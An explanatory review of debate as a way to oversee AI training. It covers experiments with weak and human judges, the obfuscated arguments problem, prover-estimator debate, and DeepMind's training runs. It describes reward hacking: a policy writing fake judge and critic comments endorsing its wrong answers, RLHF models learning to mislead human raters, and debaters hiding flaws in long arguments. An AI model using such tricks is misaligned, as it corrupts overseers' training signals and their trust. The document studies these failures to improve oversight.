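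Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on problems outside the training set, but learned to convince the judge only slowly. The two rewards measure different things, so their levels aren't directly comparable, but the result shows that much of the difficulty lies in convincing the judge. It doesn't show whether Bob's explanations were poor or the judge ignored good ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to persuade, and they left the cause for later work.

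### Whether the judge accepts a sound objection

Elasky and colleagues studied this step in five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model plays proposer and critic, and the weaker one judges. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid. The critic chooses whether to agree with the proposer's answer. The baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same answer unopposed. The researchers didn't train any model on the verdicts.

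They scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of rejected answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 averages this score with the matching score for correct answers. The judge in the earlier example, which accepts all 100 answers when 80 are correct, has a macro-F1 of only 44% because its score for wrong answers is zero.

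| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Macro-F1 gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
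| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly improved the verdicts of the first three judges. For the last two, the experiment could have failed to detect a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points, but not a larger one.

In the three successful pairs, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points from consultancy to debate, while false rejections stayed roughly level. Elasky and colleagues call this a fall in the false positive rate, which normally means the share of wrong answers that are accepted. But the F1 score for wrong answers rose by 20.8 to 24.7 points. If false rejections don't change, a ten-point fall in the share of wrong answers accepted can raise that score by at most 20 points. The reported falls are therefore probably shares of all answers, which would mean the exposure rate improved by more than 7.3 to 10.0 points.

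When judges saw the critic's opening statement as well as the answer, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 35.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5-35B and 20.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash. For Opus 4.5, it rose by 8.5 points, while the share of correct answers accepted rose by 33.3 points. Without the critic, Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve, and the critic mostly corrected that habit. Opus 4.5's verdicts improved overall, but its exposure rate fell.

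Elasky and colleagues give two conditions to explain why some pairs succeeded and others didn't. The first is that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does when the judge sees only the answer. The critic was clearly better in the three successful pairs, but in the other two it led Qwen3-4B by only 0.7 points and didn't lead gpt-oss-20B at all. In all five pairs the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage isn't enough by itself.

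Results with a larger judge support this explanation. When the researchers gave the first pair's transcripts to a judge as large as the debaters, the consultancy score rose from 69.2% to 80.5%, while the debate score barely changed, from 83.3% to 83.7%. The benefit of debate therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The original prompt had also inflated the benefit by making the smaller judge too suspicious of proposers who defended themselves unopposed. With a simpler prompt, debate helped the smaller judge by 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure.

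The second condition is that the judge tests objections instead of just summarizing them. To measure this, the researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one, so with a critic it reached most of the sampled correct verdicts without working through the problem.

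In one debate, the proposer's code worked for every n from 1 upward but failed at n = 0, and the critic stated this flaw precisely. The judge drew up a table of checks, but its row for n = 0 relied on a special case that the code didn't contain. The judge then confidently dismissed the objection, and the wrong answer passed.

Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis that fits five pairs. The successful judges' macro-F1 scores ended up within three points of their critic's, which suggests that the judges largely adopted the critic's view and that most of the errors they passed were ones the critic had missed. Following the critic this closely works when the critic is free to agree that an answer is correct. If the critic were trained to win rejections,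 a judge that followed it as closely would also reject correct answers.

Debate can also appear to miss errors when the answer key is wrong. In earlier tests by the same group on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked wrong after a debate, against 30% when they saw only the solution. The group traced this to faulty tasks. One task required a value for each day from January 1 to January 10 inclusive, but its tests required nine values. Both debaters produced ten, the judge agreed with them, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. An automated review found at least one problem in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

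Human judges may respond to debate differently than weak models do. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the basic debate condition, participants chose between two opposing statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is substantial, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

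The results for model judges were mixed. After reading a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4b fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. The proprietary models were already right 85–93% of the time before reading a debate, which left little room for improvement. The debaters also argued assigned sides of factual claims, so the experiment is better evidence about changing a judge's mind than about finding flaws in a policy's own work.

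A judge prompted to hold a false belief has more room to improve, and here too the outcome varied with the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted this way, chose the true statement 3.5% of the time before the debates and 20.2% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, even though one side in the debates argued for the truth.

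## How this differs from obfuscated arguments

A critic can know that an answer is wrong and still lose the debate because it can't find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). It can occur alongside the problem of a policy learning outputs whose flaws debaters fail to expose, but the two have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

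### An error that neither debater can locate

Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem while testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics questions, and the judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but failed at least one easy physics question. The debaters broke their claims into smaller ones, and each round continued with one disputed claim until the judge could settle it. The researchers found rules to deal with evasive answers and shifting definitions, but none to deal with a debater who defended a false answer with a long argument whose fatal error neither side could locate.

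A simple example of an obfuscated argument uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two statements is false, but not which. If she could always pick a false one, she could keep narrowing the range and find a factor within about 2,000 rounds.

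Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is far harder than checking a proof about primality tests, so a failure to find a factor means little. They also give an example in formal logic that shows how to build such an argument for any false claim.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement P that both debaters consider 50% likely, and argues that P is true and that P implies F. (An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.) Because F is false, exactly one of these two steps is false, but Bob can't say which without knowing whether P is true. Alice then supports each step in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, Q and R. Her argument now rests on four steps:

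1. Q implies P.
2. If Q implies P, then P is true.
3. R implies that P implies F.
4. If R implies that P implies F, then P implies F.

| P | The other statement | The false step |
|---|---|---|
| False | Q is true | 1 |
| False | Q is false | 2 |
| True | R is true | 3 |
| True | R is false | 4 |

Exactly one step is false, whether P, Q and R are true or false. If the three statements are independent, each step has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps, so a judge who checks one at random finds it correct 99.9% of the time.

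The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer. After many repetitions, she has either a true claim to defend or a stock of relevant falsehoods that she may assume.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. In each of two honest arguments about the physics questions, the debaters had written out about 30 claims, fewer than half of the total. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect. Even if the judge is 99% sure of each step, an argument that needs 100 independent steps is only 37% likely to be sound.

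The theoretical results of 2018 assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step, so this difficulty did not arise. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with limited debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find any single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. In the analogy to complexity theory, debate then reaches only the class MA instead of PSPACE. MA is roughly NP with a judge who can also make random choices.

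### Five differences

| | Unexposed error learned by a policy | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What is optimized | The policy's answers, for the reward that the verdict produces | A debater's argument, for winning the debate |
| Where the flaw lies | In the answer | In some step of the argument that supports a false answer |
| Who may know of it | Possibly nobody; sometimes the critic knows but fails to convince the judge | Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step fails |
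| Whether it needs a dishonest debater | No, limited debaters are enough | Yes, in Barnes and Christiano's account: someone defends an answer they know to be false |
| What would repair it | A critic that finds and explains more flaws, and a judge that accepts sound objections | Rules that let the critic win without locating the error, or a restriction to short or robust arguments |

The mistake about letter 9 in the typing problem differs from the flaw in an obfuscated argument because a critic could have pointed it out in a single sentence. The solution earned reward only because nobody did and the judge didn't notice.

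A policy can exploit debaters that are honest and never trained. Suppose a fixed critic reports every flaw it finds in a program but never checks empty inputs, and the judge relies on the critic. Programs that fail only on empty inputs then receive full reward. If they are easier to write than correct programs, the reward gives the policy no incentive to learn to write correct ones. This prediction follows from the reweighting formula, not from an experiment.

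An obfuscated argument can leave an error unexposed by keeping the critic from finding the flaw. But in the problem Barnes and Christiano describe, the critic knows that the conclusion is false. A critic that shares the policy's misreading of a question doesn't recognize that the conclusion is false, so rules that let it express a general doubt won't help.

### When the answer is itself a long argument

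The distinction between answer and argument no longer holds when the policy's output is a long proof, plan or program. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, gives the example of drafting a law. Robert Moses wrote New York laws in which a few phrases gave him great power, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice. Expert lawyers would have to read a model's entire draft to check it for such phrases.

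Moses knew where he had put the phrases, but a policy could arrive at the same structure without knowing where its flaws are, because optimization can favor long outputs in which flaws are rare and hard to find. As an invented example, suppose a critic has time to check 20 randomly chosen steps of a plan, and the judge rejects the plan only if the critic names a bad step. A plan with one bad step passes 80% of the time if it has 100 steps and 98% if it has 1,000. A correct plan always passes. At optimization strength λ = 5, training multiplies the odds of the correct plan by 2.7 relative to the shorter flawed plan but only by 1.1 relative to the longer one. If the policy finds long, slightly flawed plans much easier to write than correct ones, they will remain common.

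If the judge lets the critic win by arguing that a plan this long probably contains a mistake, correct long plans will also lose. Barnes and Christiano described the same difficulty, though here nobody has set out to deceive.

A critic can show that a program is flawed by running it on an input that produces a wrong result, without knowing which line is responsible. A false theorem may similarly have a simple counterexample. Many other outputs, such as a draft law or a ten-year plan, can't be tested this way, so obfuscation is a greater danger for them.

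### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules under which the critic doesn't have to locate the error. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. In the version of July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. The procedure draws "true" or "false" at random using Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
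2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims, and a rule agreed in advance determines the truth of the claim from theirs. The rule may require all of them to be true, for example, or most of them.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. He can therefore say that exactly one is false without saying which.
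4. The procedure draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's probability for the claim in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. After d rounds of splitting, Alice again says in which direction Bob is wrong, and the judge rules on the one small claim that remains.

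Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. The reward for each prediction is

ρ⁻ᵏ · s · (v − p),

where p is Bob's probability and s is Alice's prediction: 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The outcome v is 1 for true and 0 for false. It comes from the random draw in every round except the last, when it is the judge's ruling. The number k counts down from d to 0, and ρ is a constant greater than one, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. The initial reward for a matching answer is ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾, the smallest of all.

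These rules defeat Alice's four-step argument for F. Bob gives F a probability of zero and says that exactly one of the four steps is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Every draw from his probabilities then contains one false step, so the rule returns "false", as he predicted, and Alice gains nothing. She then picks a step, which Bob has given a 0.75 probability of being true. If she says this is too low, she gains 0.25 when the step is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. The step is true three times in four, so she gains nothing on average, and saying 0.75 is too high is no better. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to guess the false step and would have failed three times in four.

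These rules make true claims harder to defend, because Bob can use the same probabilities against an argument with no false step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's arguments to be stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of changing from its true value, the main claim has a probability of at most ρε of changing. If three studies all support a drug and the claim needs only two of them, ρ is 1.5. If the claim needs all three, ρ is 3. In general, an argument with q necessary steps has ρ = q.

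With ρ = 2 and a single round of splitting, an honest Alice with a 2-stable argument earns 0.25 if Bob is honest too. If Bob gives her true claim a probability of zero, he avoids losing that 0.25, but because her argument is stable, he must either be inconsistent or be wrong by at least 0.5 on some subclaim. Alice can find the mistake and earn at least 0.5, so Bob loses more by lying than by being honest.

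Now suppose that the true claim depends on 20 necessary steps. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 0.95 probability of being true. His estimates are consistent, so Alice can only pick a step and correctly say that 0.95 is too low. She earns 0.05 instead of 0.25, even though she has told the truth and knows that every step is correct.

The theorem guarantees completeness, meaning that an honest Alice can secure an expected reward of at least ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ against any Bob, provided that her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim that might come up. It also guarantees soundness, meaning that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob holds her average reward to at most her accuracy times ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾, plus a small error. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make Alice lose a debate she should win, but it can't help her lie.

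Bob needs more computation than Alice. The excess doesn't depend on how hard her subclaims are, but it grows roughly as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That is a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by gradient descent, repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, and each correction requires the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody can run this procedure. Training would have to produce such a Bob by other means.

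The July 2026 version also corrects the original theorem, whose definition of stability led to an error in the proof. That definition limited changes in conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the truth of others). The new definition limits changes in the overall probability of each subclaim.

### Whether the guarantee covers a separately trained policy

In the theorem, one player, Alice, both answers a question and defends the answer. If a developer keeps the policy out of the debate, a different model defends the policy's answer. The theorem doesn't cover that arrangement, but its conditions suggest where the guarantee would hold.

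Soundness applies to any strategy, so the policy and its defender could together count as Alice. But Bob must then be able to draw on whatever the policy and defender know. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models with access to the same heuristics, and that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against. This concern applies to a policy that has become more capable than its critic.

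A fixed critic fails another condition. The theorem gives a good Bob for each Alice, so a different Bob may be needed when training changes the policy. In game theory this is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

Completeness could fail even when the policy is right, because the policy may have reached its answer through patterns that it learned in training but its defender did not. The defender then can't reliably answer the subclaims, and the correct answer may earn no more reward than a wrong one.

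The guarantee also depends on the judge ruling correctly on the smallest claims. If a judge systematically approves a certain kind of false claim, those claims count as true under the theorem. Prover-estimator debate would not have stopped the weak judge described earlier from dismissing a sound objection about n = 0. A policy could still learn to exploit such mistakes.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer protocol in which Bob does not need to know what Alice knows. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

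Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers in a field support a claim, and the claim is true if a majority do. If she is wrong about the majority, then at least one sixth of all the papers don't support the claim although she says they do. If Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds she counted, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one of these, without any expertise in the field. If she relies on 50 papers out of 99, Bob can win by pointing out that a single error would reverse the result.

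This is a better guarantee for a separately trained policy because it holds for each claim rather than on average over a set of questions. It therefore doesn't weaken when training changes the kinds of answers the policy gives. Bob's strategy is also the same against every Alice. Alice's side still needs a defender who can answer the subclaims, and the judge must still rule correctly on the last subclaim.

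But the training signal can be weak. Bob catches a false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, which is 1 in 64 when ρ = 4 and there are d = 3 rounds of splitting. At that minimum, a false claim wins 98.4% of single debates, while a true claim wins all of them. A developer would need about 190 debates to catch a given false claim with 95% probability. Honesty is still the best strategy under these rules, but a policy trained on one debate per answer would receive only slightly more reward for being right.

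Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with prover-estimator debate. They used copies of small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) as prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger commercial models judged the final claims. With the smallest model, the estimator was right about 60% of the time throughout training, with no clear upward trend. The prover's reward stayed near or below zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

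Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through gradient-based training, but their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The smallest prover barely changed from its starting point, so its training hardly tested the incentives. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' rulings rather than to win under the protocol's own rewards. They did not measure obfuscation. The experiment does show that small models lack skills the protocol requires, such as splitting a claim sensibly and estimating probabilities.

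### The dispute over how much it resolves

Barnes praised the mathematics of prover-estimator debate in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. A judge can always avoid accepting false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She had posed the problem as telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that look the same, so that debate can also establish true claims.

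Jacob Pfau, another researcher working on debate, suggested that most people familiar with the problem had not thought of it in those terms, and that the result should be significant for them. He also asked whether Barnes's real objection was that the proof only shows that a good Bob exists. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He and Brown-Cohen had already said in the post that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, and that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments.

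Rejecting true claims is harmful when the verdict is used to train a policy. If the only argument for a correct answer is a long chain of necessary steps, the answer may get as little reward as a wrong one, and the policy has no incentive to give it. Training would favor answers with robust support, including less useful ones.

Much therefore depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a stable argument is always possible with enough independent pieces of evidence, but the judge must still recognize whether the evidence is independent. Barnes thinks exceptions are easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without parallel texts, though she accepts they may be rare. She also thinks the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving said that later experiments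 were too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem.

The October 2026 results support Barnes's point that the difficulty remains when every step of an argument matters. Li and colleagues prove that a protocol that gets information about human judgment only through questions needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to check an argument, whatever the protocol's rules. When all q subclaims are necessary in each round, ρ equals q, and the judge has to check roughly the whole argument. With 20 subclaims per round and three rounds, that is 8,000 rulings.

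To do better, a protocol would have to use more than the judge's answers. Barnes hopes for one that can recognize when the debaters would have found a flaw if there were one, as mathematicians often can with a proposed lemma. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one attempt, in which Bob challenges Alice to solve a related problem that he has built around a known solution. In the RSA example, he could multiply two large primes and ask her to factor the product. If she can't, her assurance that a range contains no factors is weak evidence. The approach works for some kinds of problem and fails for others, and the post leaves a general solution to future work.

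## Training with a judge alone and with a critic

A 2024 experiment with human judges found that training can produce more of the errors that judges miss. In 2026, Google DeepMind tested whether adding a critic prevents this.

### Human judges without a critic

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy against a reward that imitates people's ratings. They used language models with 7 billion parameters, some to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for their answers, and another to write programs.

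For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

Then 45 people judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

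| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Mistaken judgments (before, after) | Wrong answers accepted (before, after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, but people became much worse at judging them. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. For programs, people rejected 70.4% of these wrong answers before training and 52.1% after. This rejection rate corresponds to the exposure rate in a debate.

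After training, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. People found them hard to read and relied on running tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and their made-up evidence became more convincing.

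When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The time limits probably made it worse, since few people can read a passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes. The experiment had no critic, so it can't show whether one would have caught the errors.

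### The DeepMind runs

Kenton and colleagues used the loop described earlier to compare training with and without a critic, collecting eight judge votes per answer. Their problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. They randomly assigned half the problems to training and half to validation.

The frozen judge solves 66.7% of the validation problems when it attempts them itself. The policy starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes the judge. The main experiment has three kinds of run:

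- **Judge alone (RLAIF):** three runs with different random seeds.
- **Judge and critic:** four runs. Three differ in their word limit for Bob's critiques, and the fourth gives him a different prompt.
- **RLVR:** one run, scored by an automatic check, which gives an approximate upper limit for the others.

The judge's instructions are nearly the same with and without Bob. They include a rule to ignore persuasive language.

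### Measuring the judge

A judge that accepts everything becomes more accurate whenever the policy improves, so plain accuracy is a poor measure of reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 for one that is always wrong. The judge in the earlier example, which accepts all 50 correct answers and rejects 45 of 50 wrong ones, has an MCC of 0.90. For a judge that accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which statisticians conventionally count as 0.

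Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. But MCC depends on both how many wrong answers the judge accepts and how many correct ones it rejects, so it can't replace the exposure rate. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. One judge accepts all 75 and rejects 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Another accepts only 62 of the correct answers but rejects 20 of the wrong ones. Both have an MCC of 0.58, but the first judge's exposure rate is 40% and the second's is 80%.

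### Accuracy at the peak and afterwards

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Alice's accuracy on the validation problems peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy rose more slowly, reached a higher peak and stayed near it.

| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
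|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovers about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training on true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is sensitive to small errors because the whole gap is less than five points. It would be 37% if the single RLVR run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

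The stability after the peak matters more than the two-point gain. To find the judge-only peak of 72.6%, the researchers had to check Alice's answers against the known ones. Developers have no known answers for the tasks that debate is intended for. They would see the reward still rising and have no reason to stop, so they would probably end up with a policy well past its peak. With a critic, the stopping point matters much less.

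Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two-player runs stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and they used only about half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. After the same number of steps, Alice had therefore trained much less on solutions than in the judge-only runs. The long plateau suggests that the critic did more than delay the decline, but they don't report a judge-only run at the lower learning rate, which would separate the two explanations.

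The researchers also tested whether the players were still improving. The win rate between the current Alice and Bob can stay flat while both get better, so they had each player face slightly earlier and later versions of the other. In the run they examined, later versions of Bob did better against the same Alice only during the first quarter of training. Later versions of Alice did better against the same Bob until about 40% of the way through, when accuracy also levelled off. The later stability may mean that Alice had stopped finding new tricks rather than that Bob kept catching them.

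### How certain the two-point gain is

Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that training with a critic reaches a higher peak than training with a judge alone. For each run, they found the short stretch of training with the best validation accuracy. They then pooled the answers from these stretches into two groups, one for the three judge-only runs and one for the four critic runs.

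The researchers' calculation treats every pooled answer as independent. But the policy answers each question several times, and its answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together because some questions are harder than others. The researchers acknowledge that assuming independence makes their probabilities overconfident. If the answers carried only a quarter as much information as independent ones, the same difference would give a probability of about 93%.

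The pooled result also doesn't show how few runs there were. The critic runs differ in word limit or prompt, though the researchers checked that they behaved similarly and varied about as much as the judge-only runs. Choosing the best stretch of each run inflates its peak, and a long plateau offers more chances for a lucky reading than a short peak does. The evidence for a higher peak is therefore weaker than the 99.87% figure suggests.

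### What Alice learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In her solution to the letter problem, for example, she reached the wrong answer, 128, then added lines in which Bob finds no flaws and the judge calls the answer correct. She also used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

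Despite the rule against persuasive language, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was frozen, so only the change in Alice's solutions can explain this.

When Alice was trained with a critic, she didn't develop the same habits, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out real gaps in her reasoning, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. He often conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did by the end.

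An exchange about two thirds of the way through a critic run shows how a good objection helps the judge. The problem is to find the smallest possible value of E · F, where E = x/y + y/z + z/x, F = y/x + z/y + x/z, x, y and z are positive, and E + F = 8.

Alice wrote the product as E(8 − E) and looked for the smallest possible E. The ratios x/y, y/z and z/x multiply to 1, so they are the three roots of

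t³ − Et² + (8 − E)t − 1 = 0.

She required only that the slope of this cubic be zero somewhere. Every cubic with three real roots meets that condition, but so do some cubics with only one. Her smallest E was about 3.62, which gave a product of about 15.86.

Bob objected that the equation has only one real root at this value of E, so no x, y and z can produce that value. He was right, and the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97. The judge failed to find the minimum on its own, but it confirmed Bob's objection and rejected the answer.

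### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with a weaker judge. They switched off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Both the judge's MCC and Alice's accuracy still held up better with Bob as critic than without him, and letting Alice write a rebuttal helped further. But the weakened judge was much less stable than the standard one, even with a critic.

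Alice benefited even though Bob mostly bluffed in these runs and the judge was easy to sway. The reweighting formula may explain why. If bluffs lower the rewards for correct and wrong answers by the same amount, they don't change which answers training favors. Bob's valid objections, mostly to mistakes Alice made when copying numbers or expressions, would still lower the rewards for wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues did not test this explanation.

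The comparison is based on training curves, with no peak accuracies or probabilities reported. It is therefore weaker evidence than the main result, though it supports the same conclusion.

### Instructions to give wrong answers

In another set of runs, the prompt instructed Alice to give a wrong answer and hide a subtle mistake in her reasoning. At first she complied, though not always skillfully. One problem was to find the smallest positive integer n such that n and its second through eighth roots, each rounded down, are all different. Alice tried an approach that produced no solution, then answered 1024 without explanation. The judge eventually noticed that the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2. In other solutions, Alice mentioned the instruction to give a wrong answer.

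As training continued, Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally. Peak accuracy was close to its level under the ordinary prompt, both with and without a critic. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. Training with the critic again produced a higher peak and a more reliable judge, but the critic can't be why Alice dropped the instruction, because she also dropped it without the critic.

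With the weakened judge, the researchers also prompted Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Training didn't stop this, and Bob often invented flaws that the judge accepted. Compared with debates using ordinary prompts, the judge's verdicts were worse, but Alice reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues call this a mild stress test. Training can easily override an instruction when following it lowers the reward. A model that had learned to hide mistakes might be harder to correct, especially if the judge already missed its mistakes and gave it full reward.

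### Fooling the judge on new questions

A trick that works on many questions helps a policy more than one that works on a few. Kenton and colleagues trained on a random 20% of the original training problems and tested on new ones to see how well different skills carry over.

With RLVR, the reward rose faster than before on the training problems but ended up lower on new ones, because the policy had partly fitted itself to the problems it had seen. With the judge alone, the gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones grew much less. The researchers conclude that the ability to fool a judge carries over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. The comments that Alice invents and attributes to the judge fit this explanation, because she can add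 them to any solution.

The main runs showed the same pattern, with a larger gap between training and validation rewards for RLVR than for either kind of run with a judge. The comparison is indirect, because RLVR rewards only correct answers, while the judge's reward can also rise when the judge accepts wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues say they don't understand why RLVR's gap is larger.

If judge-fooling spreads as easily as claimed, developers can't make training safe just by removing most of the questions on which the judge is easy to fool. The policy could still learn a trick from the remaining few and use it everywhere.

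### Errors that remained

At its peak, the policy trained with a critic still got about 25% of validation problems wrong, compared with about 23% for the RLVR policy, which earned no reward for wrong answers. Most of the errors therefore probably reflect the limits of the model and its training, not faulty verdicts. But Kenton and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers the judge accepted, so their results don't show what share of wrong answers were exposed.

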